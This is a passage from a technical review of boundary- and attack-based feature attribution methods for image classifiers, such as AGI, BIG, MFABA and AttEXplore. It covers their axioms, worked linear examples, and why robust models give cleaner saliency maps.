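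With a single step there is no path, and AttEXplore ranks pixels by the averaged absolute gradient around the input. Zhu and colleagues included this version in a test of different step counts. Its insertion scores were 0.424 on Inception-v3, 0.347 on ResNet-50 and 0.265 on VGG-16, compared with 0.464, 0.402 and 0.310 for the usual ten steps. AttEXplore can thus achieve most of its score without approaching a boundary. Another variant, labelled "NoAttack", presumably leaves out the spectral alterations. Its scores of 0.396, 0.258 and 0.212 are almost the same as the saliency map's 0.397, 0.256 and 0.209.

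For MFABA the reduction is only approximate, because Zhu and colleagues average the gradients at the two ends of each step. In the smooth version, a feature's credit for step $j$ is

$$\tfrac{\eta}{2}\big(|g_j| + \mathrm{sign}(g_j)\,g_{j+1}\big)$$

This is the average of two absolute gradients as long as the gradient keeps its sign during the step. If the sign flips, the second term becomes negative, and the credit is negative when the new gradient is larger in magnitude than the old one.

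The sharp version moves each feature in proportion to its gradient, so each feature's credit is roughly $\eta\,g_i^2/\|g\|$. Zhu and colleagues illustrate the two versions with two pixels, whose gradients are 0.01 and 0.71. The smooth version gives the second pixel about 71 times the credit of the first, and the sharp version gives it about 5,000 times. Squaring the gradients would make a heatmap look more concentrated even if the model's behaviour were not.

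MFABA's printed pseudocode also puts a minus sign in front of the total, but the equations in the text do not. With gradients of the loss, the minus sign makes nearly every score negative and reverses the ranking. The sign is correct for gradients of the class probability, which falls during the attack, so the code probably uses those.

AGI takes its steps from the gradient of the rival's probability $P_j$ and its credit from the gradient of the predicted class's probability $P_c$. In the formula of Pan and colleagues, a feature's credit for one step is

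$$-\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\!\left(\frac{\partial P_j}{\partial x_i}\right)\frac{\partial P_c}{\partial x_i}$$

With only two softmax classes, $P_j = 1 - P_c$, so each gradient is the negative of the other and the credit is $\varepsilon\,|\partial P_c/\partial x_i|$. With more classes, the credit has the same size but can be negative. Suppose that brightening a pixel raises the probability of "cat" at a rate of 0.10 and that of "car" at 0.05, and lowers that of "dog" at 0.15. For a picture of a cat, the attack towards "dog" gives the pixel a credit of $+0.10\varepsilon$, while the attack towards "car" gives it $-0.10\varepsilon$.

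All of AGI's attacks start from the same image, so their first steps use the same gradient of $P_c$, and their contributions to a pixel's attribution differ only in sign. Adding these contributions gives the absolute saliency map, with each pixel scaled by $\varepsilon$ and by the difference between the number of positive and negative contributions. If changing a pixel to make "cat" more probable lowers the probability of 14 of 20 sampled classes and raises that of the other 6, the pixel gets $8\varepsilon$ times its absolute gradient. After the first step, the attacks take different routes, and the sums become harder to interpret.

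A similar reduction exists for layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that distributes the output score backwards through the network. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes that one version of this method is the same as gradient times input on ReLU networks without constant terms.

### A worked example with three features

A linear model shows most clearly how these methods differ from IG. Let the score of the predicted class be

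$$f(x) = 3x_1 - x_2 + 0.5x_3$$

with the decision boundary at $f = 0$. At the input $(1, 1, 2)$ the score is 3.

BIG needs the closest point on the boundary. The shortest route there moves each feature in proportion to its weight and ends at about $(0.12, 1.29, 1.85)$. For a linear model with weights $w$ and score $m$, the resulting attribution is

$$\mathrm{BIG}_i = m\,\frac{w_i^2}{\sum_k w_k^2}$$

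An attack with small signed steps changes every feature by the same amount, here 2/3, and ends at $(0.33, 1.67, 1.33)$. Its attribution is

$$m\,\frac{|w_i|}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

| Method | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3 | −1 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| IG from $(0, 0, 0)$ | 3 | −1 | 1 | 3 |
| BIG | 2.63 | 0.29 | 0.07 | 3 |
| Signed steps to the boundary | 2 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 3 |

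The last three rows all satisfy completeness, but they give $x_2$ attributions of different signs. $x_2$ lowers the model's score, and IG gives it −1. The boundary methods give it a positive attribution because raising $x_2$ helps the attack reach the boundary. In a linear model, neither boundary formula can produce a negative attribution, since squares and absolute values are never negative.

In these formulas, the input affects only the total $m$. The proportions between the features depend on the weights alone, so every input gets the same ranking of features. Heatmap software usually rescales the scores to fill the colour range, which would make the heatmaps for all inputs identical.

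This includes inputs on the other side of the boundary. At $(0, 2, 0)$, $f$ is −2, so the model predicts the other class with a score of 2. Only $x_2$ differs from zero, and IG from a zero baseline gives it the full 2 points. BIG gives $(1.76, 0.20, 0.05)$, ranking $x_1$ first even though $x_1$ is 0, because raising $x_1$ is the quickest way to reverse the decision.

The difference between squares and absolute values comes from which distance the attack minimises. BIG minimises Euclidean distance, while equal steps in every feature minimise the largest change to any single feature. Minimising the sum of the absolute changes would move only $x_1$, which would then receive all 3 points.

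Deep networks are less simple because their gradients vary from input to input. The ranking stays the same only for inputs in the same polytope whose attacks don't leave it. BIG can also give a feature a negative score when its average gradient along the line has the opposite sign to the attack's displacement.

Even so, the tendency towards positive scores also appears in real networks. On a standard ResNet50, Wang and colleagues found that the positive share of the attributions inside the box around the labelled object was 87% for BIG, compared with 50% for saliency maps, 51% for IG and 58% for AGI. They counted a high share as a merit, on what they call the naive assumption that every feature in the box is relevant, and suggested that a baseline on the boundary filters out noise. A simpler explanation, based on the linear formula, is that the search picks a displacement that lowers the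 predicted class's lead, so the displacement and the gradient tend to match in sign. AGI's much lower share would be expected if many of its target classes gain probability together with the predicted class.

### Contribution or sensitivity

In the example, IG measures how much each feature contributed to the score of 3, relative to an input of all zeros. BIG and the signed attack instead measure how much of the score would be lost through changes in each feature as the input moves to the boundary. This loss reflects the score's sensitivity to each feature, weighted by how far the attack moves that feature.

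The distinction matters most when a feature counts against the decision. Suppose a bank's model approves a loan despite the applicant's high debt. IG with an average applicant as the baseline would give debt a negative score. A boundary method would probably give it a positive score, since more debt would reverse the approval. Someone who reads positive scores as reasons for the approval would wrongly conclude that the debt had helped.

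An applicant or auditor usually wants to know each feature's contribution, because it shows what counted for and against the decision. Measuring contribution requires a meaningful baseline, such as the average applicant. Sensitivity near the boundary is more useful to a bank deciding which figures to double-check before it pays out, or to an engineer studying how an attacker could fool the model. It needs no such baseline, but it can rank a feature highly even if that feature did not contribute to the score.

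In an image heatmap, a boundary method highlights the pixels that an attack could use most effectively, but people tend to read a bright area as the part of the picture that led to the model's prediction. The two sets of pixels may overlap a great deal, since a network often responds most strongly to changes in the object itself, but the formulas don't guarantee it.

The attack retains the direction in which each feature moves, which the scores lose. In the three-feature example, BIG's displacement from the input to the boundary is $(-0.88, +0.29, -0.15)$, so the attack lowered $x_1$ and $x_3$ and raised $x_2$. Showing this vector next to the heatmap would let users see which way each feature has to move to reach the boundary.

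*Local Additive Feature Attribution* cites a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. The survey argues that asking which of two methods is correct is usually ill-posed, because the methods rest on different assumptions. The example supports this view, since each row of the table is calculated correctly, though a method can still be the wrong one for a given purpose.

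### Completeness and the size of the steps

With finite steps, the attack-based methods satisfy completeness only approximately.

For MFABA, Zhu and colleagues report error rates of 0.012 and 0.042, but they print the formula for the error rate as

$$\left|\frac{\sum_i \mathrm{attr}(x^i)}{L(x_n) - L(x_0)}\right|$$

If completeness held perfectly, this ratio would be 1, but the text treats low values as good. The formula therefore most likely should have subtracted 1 from the ratio before taking the absolute value. If so, the results are good. As written, the formula would mean that the scores account for only 1% to 4% of the change in loss, and that the cruder first-order sum, which has higher values, is more complete. Anyone who wants to reproduce the results needs to know which quantity the code computes.

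Another weakness of first-order sums such as AttEXplore's is that their credits add up even when the attack makes no progress. For example, suppose the loss is $L(x) = -|x|$, which has a sharp peak at 0, and the attack starts at −0.05 with steps of 0.1. It jumps to 0.05, then back to −0.05, and so on. The loss is the same after every step, but each step adds a credit of 0.1, so ten steps give a total of 1.

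Smaller steps do not fix this error. An attack that starts at −0.005 and takes 100 steps of 0.01 covers the same total distance and also ends with a total of 1. The error would shrink on a smooth function, because the gradient approaches zero near a peak, but ReLU networks have kinks like the one in the example. MFABA's rule handles this case correctly because it averages the gradients 1 and −1 to zero.

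The problem could affect AttEXplore in particular, because its equations have no rule for stopping at the boundary. A pixel whose value changes direction at every step keeps accumulating attribution. Zhu and colleagues do not report how far AttEXplore's totals deviate from the change in loss.

### Sensitivity and flat regions

Sensitivity requires a feature to have a non-zero score if changing it alone altered the output. As Yavari and colleagues concede, completeness doesn't guarantee this for an attack, because a non-zero total shows only that at least one feature has a non-zero score.

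Attributions computed along a path can satisfy completeness but fail sensitivity. For example, let $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$, with baseline $(0, 1)$ and input $(1, 1)$. Only $x_1$ differs, and the output rises from 0 to 1. Suppose the path first lowers $x_2$ to 0, then raises $x_1$ to 1, and finally brings $x_2$ back to 1. While $x_1$ changes, $x_2$ is 0, so the gradient for $x_1$ is 0 and $x_1$ gets no credit. The full attribution of 1 goes to $x_2$, even though it has the same value at both ends of the path.

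The reduction to absolute gradients implies that AttEXplore would not produce this result. If $x_1$ differs between the two ends, the attack must have moved it at some step. A signed attack moves a feature only if its gradient is non-zero, and the feature then gets a positive credit that no later step can cancel. The appendix to the AttEXplore paper hints at this argument by describing the process as "not retroactive", but it doesn't mention that the credits can never be negative, which the argument depends on. The argument does not extend to AGI with more than two classes, where a feature's positive and negative credits can cancel.

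The practical reason for the axiom was saturation, but the attacks can also fail when a function saturates. Both Pan and colleagues and the MFABA paper use the earlier example, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, to show why saliency maps are inadequate. If an attack starts on the flat part of this function, at $x = 2$, the gradient is zero there too. The sign of zero is zero, so the attack never moves. Both AGI and the smooth version of MFABA then return a score of zero, and the sharp version would divide zero by zero.

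If the boundary were at $f = 0.5$ and BIG's search found it, BIG would give $x$ a score of 0.5. A search that follows gradients from the input would get stuck too, although one with a random start might not. AttEXplore similarly depends on some of its altered copies landing where the function's gradient is nonzero.

This failure is probably rare in large networks, where gradients are seldom exactly zero. Signed steps don't shrink with the gradient, so an attack can usually leave a nearly flat region and accumulate attribution where the gradient is larger. IG from a distant baseline doesn't depend on the attack's ability to leave the flat region, because its path crosses the steeper region regardless of the gradient at the input.

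### Does AGI break symmetry?

In their comparison table, Wang and colleagues list IG and BIG as satisfying symmetry, but not AGI. They infer this from AGI's path, saying that a non-linear path "should cause AGI fail to meet the symmetry axiom". But a non-linear path does not by itself violate symmetry. Lundstrom and colleagues cite Lerma and Lucas (2021), who found that other single-path methods satisfy all of IG's axioms, including symmetry, and are easy to construct.

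Whether a method preserves symmetry depends on which function's gradients determine its path. Suppose a function stays the same when $x_1$ and $x_2$ are swapped, and the two have equal values in the input. The function's gradients with respect to them are then equal too, so an attack that follows those gradients changes both by the same amount. They remain equal at every later step and receive equal attribution, even if the path curves through the other features. MFABA therefore preserves symmetry, because it uses the loss both to determine its path and to compute its attributions. AGI also preserves symmetry when there are two classes, because the other class's probability is 1 minus that of the predicted class.

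AGI can treat the two features differently only if the rival class does. Consider three classes with scores

$$f_A = x_1 + x_2, \qquad f_B = x_2 - x_1, \qquad f_C = x_1 - x_2$$

Swapping the features only swaps the scores of B and C, so the probability of A stays the same. At the input $(1, 1)$, the model predicts A with probability 0.79. An attack towards B lowers $x_1$ and raises $x_2$ until it reaches the boundary at $(0, 2)$. With very small steps, AGI attributes 0.35 to $x_1$ and −0.06 to $x_2$. IG applied to the same probability, with $(0, 0)$ as the baseline, attributes 0.23 to each feature.

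The attack towards C gives the mirror image, and adding the two makes the attributions equal again, at 0.29 each. In this example the asymmetry comes from leaving out a rival class, which happens regularly in AGI because it samples classes at random.

BIG does no better here. The closest boundary points to $(1, 1)$ are $(0, 1)$ and $(1, 0)$, both at a distance of 1, and the search must return one of them. If it returns $(0, 1)$, BIG attributes the full one-point drop in A's score to $x_1$ and nothing to $x_2$.

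Strictly speaking, neither result violates the axiom, which applies only when the two features also have equal values in the baseline. The attack ends at $(0, 2)$ and the search at $(0, 1)$, and the features differ at both points. For AGI to break the axiom as written, the rival would have to make the features unequal along the path, and the path would have to end where they are equal again. The contrast in Wang and colleagues' table is therefore hard to defend. Both methods can treat interchangeable features unequally, because in both the baseline depends on the model. The random alterations in AttEXplore and FAMPE also cause unequal treatment, since each draw changes two interchangeable pixels by different amounts.

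### What the uniqueness theorem covers

The claim that only path methods satisfy completeness, implementation invariance, linearity and the dummy axiom is false as stated. Linearity means that the attributions for a weighted sum of two models are the same weighted sum of their attributions. The dummy axiom requires a score of zero for any feature that never affects the output.

Lundstrom and colleagues disprove the original claim with the function $x_1 x_2$, baseline $(0, 0)$ and input $(1, 0)$. Their path goes through $(0, 1)$ and then $(1, 1)$, which gives $x_1$ a score of 1 and $x_2$ a score of −1. A monotone path, on which each feature moves in only one direction, could not give a negative score here because the function never falls as either feature rises. Attribution along their path satisfies all four axioms, but no average over monotone paths gives the same scores. Two later uniqueness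 claims from 2020, by Xu and colleagues and by Sundararajan and Najmi, fail for similar reasons.

Lundstrom and colleagues repair the claim by adding an axiom called non-decreasing positivity. It requires that no feature get a negative score if the output never falls as features move from their baseline values towards their input values. For smooth functions, they prove that a method satisfies completeness, linearity, the dummy axiom and this new one exactly when it is an average over monotone paths. The result extends to ReLU networks if the parts of the paths that lie on the network's kinks have zero total length. It is still an open question whether the original axioms restrict the choice to averages over paths, monotone or not.

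The repaired theorem singles out a family of methods rather than IG itself. It doesn't cover the boundary-based methods, because it assumes the path depends only on the baseline and the input. An attack's path and BIG's baseline also depend on the model.

Boundary-based methods do not satisfy the linearity axiom. Take the models $2x_1$ and $x_2$ at the input $(1, 2)$, each with its boundary at zero. BIG gives $(2, 0)$ for the first and $(0, 2)$ for the second, which add up to $(2, 2)$. For the combined model $2x_1 + x_2$, BIG gives $(3.2, 0.8)$ and signed steps give $(2.67, 1.33)$, while IG from zero gives $(2, 2)$. With boundary-based methods, the explanation of an ensemble therefore need not be the average of the explanations of its members. All of these methods do satisfy the dummy axiom, because a feature that never affects the output always has a gradient of zero.

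Non-decreasing positivity also explains why the boundary methods lose the gradient's sign. In the three-feature example, the attack moves every feature in the direction that lowers the score, so moving any of them back towards the input raises it, and under the axiom no attribution can be negative. A different monotone path would not restore the sign, because the loss comes from using the attack's end point as the baseline.

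Lundstrom and colleagues discuss one more axiom, affine scale invariance, which requires that attributions not depend on the units of the features. A model that takes temperature in Celsius should have the same attributions as an equivalent model that takes it in Fahrenheit. IG satisfies this axiom if the analyst converts the baseline along with the input.

The boundary methods' attributions depend on the features' units, because the units determine which changes to the input count as small. Suppose $x_3$ in the three-feature example is a length in millimetres, and the analyst switches to centimetres. Its value falls from 2 to 0.2, its weight rises from 0.5 to 5, and the model's predictions stay the same. IG from zero still gives $(3, -1, 1)$. BIG changes from $(2.63, 0.29, 0.07)$ to $(0.77, 0.09, 2.14)$, and signed steps from $(2, 0.67, 0.33)$ to $(1, 0.33, 1.67)$, so the least important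 feature becomes the most important. This is a minor issue for images, because pixels share a common scale. For medical or financial data, an analyst would have to choose and justify a scale for every feature before running the attack.

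## Why gradients and boundary normals agree in robust models

Boundary-based attribution grew out of an attempt to explain why the saliency maps of robust models look much cleaner than those of ordinary models. Wang and colleagues argue that in a robust model the gradient at the input closely matches the normal of the nearest decision boundary. Their measurements show better agreement, but most of the published improvement comes from robust models having smaller gradients. Agreement also can't explain why the maps look clean, because an ordinary model's boundary normals highlight objects no better than its gradients do.

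### Cleaner maps after adversarial training

Adversarial training makes a model robust by attacking it while it learns. For each training image, an attack such as PGD searches for the perturbation $\delta$ of limited size that raises the loss most. Training then adjusts the weights $\theta$ to lower the loss on the perturbed image:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

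*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) shows the loss gradients of standard and adversarially trained networks for handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and a simplified ImageNet. The standard networks' gradients looked like noise, while the robust networks' gradients followed edges and other visible features. The researchers only clipped extreme values and rescaled the maps for display. Rescaling removes differences in overall size, so smaller gradients can't explain why the robust networks' maps look cleaner.

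### Proposition 1

Wang and colleagues' explanation starts from how fast the saliency map changes. Let $g(x)$ be the saliency map at $x$, and suppose it changes at a rate of at most $\lambda$ within a distance $\delta$ of the input:

$$\|g(x') - g(x)\| \le \lambda\,\|x'-x\| \quad \text{whenever } \|x'-x\|\le\delta$$

Proposition 1 applies when the closest boundary point $x'$ lies within that distance. If $n$ is the boundary normal there, then

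$$\|n - g(x)\| \le \lambda\,\|x - x'\|$$

The proof has one step. Wang and colleagues take $n$ to be the gradient of the class score at $x'$, so $n = g(x')$, and the second inequality is the first one applied to the boundary point. The proposition therefore compares the saliency map with BSM, which, as explained earlier, need not be a true normal.

The bound can be too loose to be useful. In the earlier two-feature example, the saliency map at $(0,0)$ is $(-1, 0)$ and BSM is $(-1, -3)$. The gradient jumps by 3 at a distance of 1 from the input, so $\lambda$ must be at least 3. The boundary is 2.21 away, which makes the bound at least 6.6. The two vectors have lengths of 1 and 3.2, so a bound of 6.6 allows them to point in opposite directions.

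Robustness may tighten the bound by lowering $\lambda$, but it also loosens the bound by moving the boundary further away. On ImageNet, the boundary was on average almost five times as far away for the most robust ResNet50 as for the standard one, so $\lambda$ has to fall almost fivefold before the bound gets any tighter.

Wang and colleagues rely on earlier studies for the link between robust predictions and a small $\lambda$. Srinivas and Fleuret's objection applies here too. Adding the same rapidly varying function to every class score can make $\lambda$ arbitrarily large, so the link isn't guaranteed. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) suggests that the gradients of robust classifiers are hard to manipulate this way because the attacks in adversarial training depend on them. But those attacks follow the gradient of the loss, where the added function cancels, so adversarial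 training doesn't rule out this manipulation.

### Theorem 1 and SmoothGrad

Randomised smoothing makes a trained model more robust without retraining it. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to many copies of the input and returns the most common prediction. Averaging the class scores of the noisy copies instead gives a smoothed model whose gradient saliency map is the SmoothGrad map of the original model.

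Theorem 1 applies to a smoothed one-layer network, $\mathrm{ReLU}(w^\top x)$, whose gradient stays above some minimum length near the input. For this network, the saliency maps at the input and at the closest adversarial example differ by at most about $\lambda$, and this $\lambda$ shrinks in proportion to $1/\sigma$. More smoothing should therefore bring the gradient closer to the boundary normal.

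The proof has a gap. It limits the difference to a multiple of the distance to the boundary, then replaces that distance with the radius within which smoothing guarantees the prediction. The boundary lies at least that far away and may lie further, so the substitution can make the bound too small. The version that Wang and colleagues published in 2022 has a new theorem, whose proof gives the smoothed gradient exactly. With $\Phi$ for the cumulative normal distribution, it is

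$$g(x) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{w^\top x}{\sigma\|w\|}\right) w$$

The gradient is a positive multiple of $w$ at every point, so the two maps have the same direction at every noise level and can differ only in length. The new bound on that difference falls steadily as the noise grows, but the actual difference may not. If $w$ has length 1 and $w^\top x$ is 1 at the input and 0.2 at the boundary point, the lengths differ by 0.02 for $\sigma = 0.1$, by 0.26 for $\sigma = 1$ and by 0.03 for $\sigma = 10$. In a deep network, the gradient's direction changes from one polytope to the next, and a one-layer model can't show whether smoothing reduces those changes.

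The evidence for deep networks is therefore experimental. Wang and colleagues compared SmoothGrad maps at the input and at an adversarial example for 500 ImageNet images, using ResNet50 and 50 noisy copies per image. The distance between the maps shrank as the noise increased. Their attack stopped only when fewer than 10% of the noisy copies kept the original label, so the adversarial examples were probably well past the smoothed model's boundary. Averaging over more noise also tends to shorten gradients, which reduces the distance even if their directions don't become more similar.

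The first version of the paper concludes from the theorem that SmoothGrad is the better choice when finding the boundary takes too much computation. SmoothGrad needs 50 gradients, while the PGD stage of the boundary search alone can take 700 steps. But the theorem is about the smoothed model's boundary, and the published version acknowledges that SmoothGrad may be less faithful to the original model, which is the one the user wants explained.

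### Distances and directions

Wang and colleagues tested the account on correctly classified images, 1,500 from ImageNet and 5,000 from CIFAR-10. The table gives average Euclidean distances for ResNet50 networks. The robust models' labels give the limit on training perturbations, either in Euclidean distance ($\ell_2$) or in the change to any single pixel value ($\ell_\infty$).

| Model | Input to boundary | Saliency map to BSM | IG to BIG | IG to AGI |
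|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard | 0.12 | 59.96 | 31.22 | 28.20 |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$ 0.5 | 1.10 | 1.23 | 2.73 | 1.43 |
| ImageNet, standard | 0.55 | 8.48 | 17.07 | 13.52 |
| ImageNet, $\ell_2$ 3.0 | 2.62 | 0.41 | 0.69 | 0.36 |
| ImageNet, $\ell_\infty$ 4/255 | 2.06 | 2.25 | 1.74 | 1.19 |
| ImageNet, $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | 1.95 | 1.61 | 1.45 | 0.86 |

Attributions are much closer to each other in every robust model than in its standard counterpart. On ImageNet, the distance between the saliency map and BSM is 8.48 for the standard model and 0.41 for the $\ell_2$ robust model, and the distance between IG and BIG is 17.07 and 0.69, respectively.

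These distances depend on the size of the gradients as well as their direction. Dividing all of a model's class scores by 10 would not change its predictions or boundaries, but it would divide the last three columns by 10. The paper's appendix describes normalising heatmaps for display and for one of the localisation scores, but not for these distances.

Robust models are almost certain to have smaller gradients. The average slope of the predicted class's lead in score over its rival, between the input and the boundary, is the lead divided by the distance. Robust training reduces the lead and increases the distance. According to *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026), robust networks are typically 60% to 70% confident on CIFAR-10 images they classify correctly, whereas standard networks are often at least 95% confident. If one rival class has all the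 remaining probability, 95% confidence corresponds to a lead of 2.9 and 65% to a lead of 0.6. If the boundary were also nine times as far away, the average slope would fall by a factor of about 40.

In their conference slides, Wang and colleagues report the cosine distance between the saliency map and the boundary normal, a measure of direction alone. It fell from 0.28 to 0.13 on ImageNet and from 0.44 to 0.05 on CIFAR-10. The slides don't define cosine distance, but it usually means 1 minus the cosine of the angle. By that definition, the typical angle fell from about 44 to 30 degrees on ImageNet and from about 56 to 18 degrees on CIFAR-10.

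The improvement in direction is therefore real but much smaller than it appears from the table. Two vectors of equal length $L$ at a cosine distance of $c$ are $L\sqrt{2c}$ apart. Applying this formula to the averages splits the 21-fold fall in distance on ImageNet into a 14-fold fall from shorter gradients and a 1.5-fold fall from closer directions. On CIFAR-10, the 49-fold fall splits into factors of about 16 and 3. Still, the directions agree better even though the boundary is several times further away, which is some evidence for the account.

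The distances between the IG and BIG maps are even less informative about direction. BIG's scores are tiny compared with those of IG from a black image, because BIG multiplies gradients by the attack's change to each pixel value. On the standard ImageNet model, a boundary distance of 0.55 makes that change only about 0.0014 for a typical value, so the distance between the two maps is roughly the length of the IG map. The fall from 17.07 to 0.69 is therefore probably due mostly to IG's scores shrinking. The slides give no cosine distance for this pair.

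### Does agreement explain the cleaner maps?

To link agreement with interpretability, Wang and colleagues measured how close each attribution was to its boundary-based counterpart on the standard ImageNet model. They then correlated this closeness, across images, with four measures of how well the attribution matches the box around the labelled object.

| Measure | Saliency map and BSM | IG and BIG | IG and AGI |
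|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap of positive pixels with the box | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| Share of positive attribution inside the box | 0.46 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Positive share of the attribution inside the box | −0.19 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Concentration around a centre | 0.07 | −0.03 | −0.03 |

The first two measures show a moderate relation. The other two show almost no relation or a weak one that differs in sign. Wang and colleagues suggest this may be because those scores depend more on the choice of baseline. Even the highest correlation, 0.46, accounts for only about a fifth of the variation between images. Closeness here again means raw distance, so the correlations may partly reflect which images have small gradients. Repeating the analysis with cosines would show whether they do.

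Matching the boundary normal is not enough to make a map clean, because BSM is the gradient at the boundary and still localises objects less well on the standard ImageNet model than on the robust one. BSM and the saliency map both put 47% of their positive attribution inside the box on the standard model, and both put 60% there on the robust model. Robust training therefore improved the gradients at the boundary as much as those at the input. The account may explain why the two gradients agree, but the improvement in both needs another explanation.

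### Rival explanations

Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, propose that the gradient of a robust model resembles the image itself. For a linear model with two classes and no constant term, the distance to the boundary is

$$\frac{|w^\top x|}{\|w\|} = \|x\|\,|\cos\theta|$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the image and the gradient. An image of a given length can be far from the boundary only if the gradient points along it, so a robust linear model must have a saliency map that looks like the picture. Constant terms weaken the link, because they can move the boundary away without turning the gradient. *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (2026) gives a related result, in which the distance to the boundary can't exceed the length of the image plus an allowance for the constant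 terms.

To test the idea, Etmann and colleagues trained networks of varying robustness by penalising the size of the loss gradient. The median alignment between gradient and image rose with the median robustness on handwritten digits and ImageNet, although on digits it eventually levelled off. Within a single ImageNet model, however, alignment was not visibly better for images further from the boundary. The theory therefore describes differences between models better than differences between images. Alignment is also an imperfect measure of interpretability, since a map that copied the image would score perfectly.

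One of their results supports the boundary account. They estimated each image's distance to the boundary from the margin and its gradient at the input, as if the network were linear. On ImageNet, these estimates correlated closely with the distances found with the Carlini-Wagner attack, so the margin's gradient at the input carries information about the nearby boundary.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue that images contain patterns that predict the label well but that people can't see and small perturbations can reverse. Standard training uses these non-robust features because they improve accuracy, and robust training discourages them. To show that non-robust features are useful for classification, Ilyas and colleagues added small perturbations to CIFAR-10 images so that a standard network assigned each to a randomly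 chosen class, and then relabelled the images with that class. Nearly all the new labels looked wrong to a person, but a network trained on them still classified 63.3% of the original test images correctly.

If this account is right, the noisy saliency map of a standard model may be accurate. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that explanations of such a model can't be both meaningful to people and faithful to the model, and that methods such as SmoothGrad hide features the model uses. BIG may also be hiding such features whenever it produces a clean heatmap for a standard network.

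Later work disputes parts of this account. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether non-robust features are useful in their own right, because the experiments extract them from supervised models. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes adversarial examples that exploit non-robust features from "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in one set of weights. This distinction matters for BIG and BSM because the nearest boundary could reflect either a non-robust feature or a blind spot, and a normal at a blind spot reveals little about what the model learned from the data.

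The most specific explanation comes from Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* They assume that realistic images lie on a thin curved surface in pixel space, called the data manifold. A gradient then has one part along the surface, which points towards other realistic images, and one part that leads off it. Small random noise $u$ changes the output by about $\nabla f \cdot u$, so the average squared change is proportional to $\|\nabla f\|^2$. The share of that change due to off-manifold noise is

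$$\frac{\|\nabla f_{\text{off}}\|^2}{\|\nabla f\|^2}$$

A model is therefore relatively insensitive to off-manifold noise exactly when its gradient lies mostly along the manifold. The ratio doesn't depend on the overall size of the gradient, so the objection to Wang and colleagues' distances doesn't apply to it.

Robust training penalises sensitivity in all directions, but the model needs some sensitivity along the manifold to tell the classes apart. Off-manifold sensitivity can fall without reducing accuracy on real images. Srinivas and colleagues found that as they strengthened the robust training of ResNet18 networks on CIFAR-10, off-manifold sensitivity fell first while on-manifold sensitivity stayed roughly constant. With even stronger training, on-manifold sensitivity fell too, and accuracy dropped sharply.

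Srinivas and colleagues also measured how closely the gradients resembled those of a diffusion model, an image generator that approximates the true distribution of images. The resemblance peaked at moderate robustness and then declined. The boundary account doesn't explain the decline, since more smoothing should only bring gradients and normals closer together. Nobody appears to have measured the boundary normals of these over-robust models, so the comparison isn't conclusive. But off-manifold robustness predicts both the rise and the decline, which makes it the better supported explanation of why the maps look clean. Its main gap is the lack of a rigorous proof that robust training produces off-manifold robustness.

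Other studies are consistent with this. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) had already proposed that adversarial training keeps gradients close to the image manifold, and *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient Based Explanations* (2023) found that $\ell_2$ adversarial training improved this alignment on every dataset it examined. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) relies on the idea, but does not test it, when it uses robust networks to measure distances between images.

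The manifold and boundary accounts are compatible. If robust training removes off-manifold sensitivity at both the input and the boundary, the gradients there can differ in fewer directions. They should then look cleaner and agree better, without either change causing the other.

### Ordinary IG in a robust model

In the first version of their paper, Wang and colleagues conclude that the boundary search is unnecessary with a robust model, because methods that need little compute, such as IG, give "effectively identical" explanations. The published version omits this claim, and the paper's scores don't support it. BIG's lead over IG in the share of positive attribution inside the object's box widened from 4 percentage points on the standard ImageNet model to 9 on the robust model (74% versus 65%).

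A weaker version of the advice is better supported. IG on the robust model scored 65% and BIG on the standard model scored 54%, so on this measure robust training helped more than switching to BIG. This is useful to someone who hasn't chosen a model yet and can accept some loss of accuracy. It doesn't help someone who has to explain a standard model already in use, because the robust model's heatmap explains a different model.

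## Adversarial examples or realistic counterfactuals as the endpoint

For a standard model, the images at both ends of a boundary-based path usually look the same to a person. Each pixel's score is its share of the confidence the model loses along the path, so a bright area in the heatmap marks pixels where an almost invisible change lowered that confidence. With a black baseline, a bright area instead marks something that one image contains and the other lacks, which is how most people read a heatmap. Several newer methods are designed to end the path at an image that differs in a way people can recognise, or at least to keep the path away from strange inputs.

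### The objection and the reply

In *IG²*, Zhuo and Ge (2024) give three criteria for a good baseline: the model assigns it to another class, it resembles the training data, and it is closely related to the input. They say a black image meets none of these criteria. An adversarial example found with PGD meets the first and third, but they consider it usually unrealistic. *Manifold Integrated Gradients* adds that invisible perturbations usually move the input off the data manifold, where a path can accumulate irregular gradients.

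The objection also applies to black baselines, but in a different way. A mid-grey image of 224 by 224 pixels lies at a Euclidean distance of 194 from a black one. For ResNet50, BIG's line is typically hundreds of times shorter, so every point on it is very close to a real image. The line's direction is unusual, however, because no natural change to a scene would alter the pixels that way.

One possible reply follows from Wang and colleagues' view that an explanation should show what separates the classes for the model, rather than what is absent from the baseline. If both ends of the path show the same ladybird, the ladybird can't explain why the model labels the two images differently, so keeping it in both removes it from the comparison.

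The reply is right that a path to an adversarial example shows how the model's output depends on the change the attack made. But it doesn't follow that these pixels show the ladybird. It also doesn't follow that the model relies on the same pattern of change when it classifies ordinary photographs, because the attack may have found a blind spot.

### What separates an adversarial example from a counterfactual

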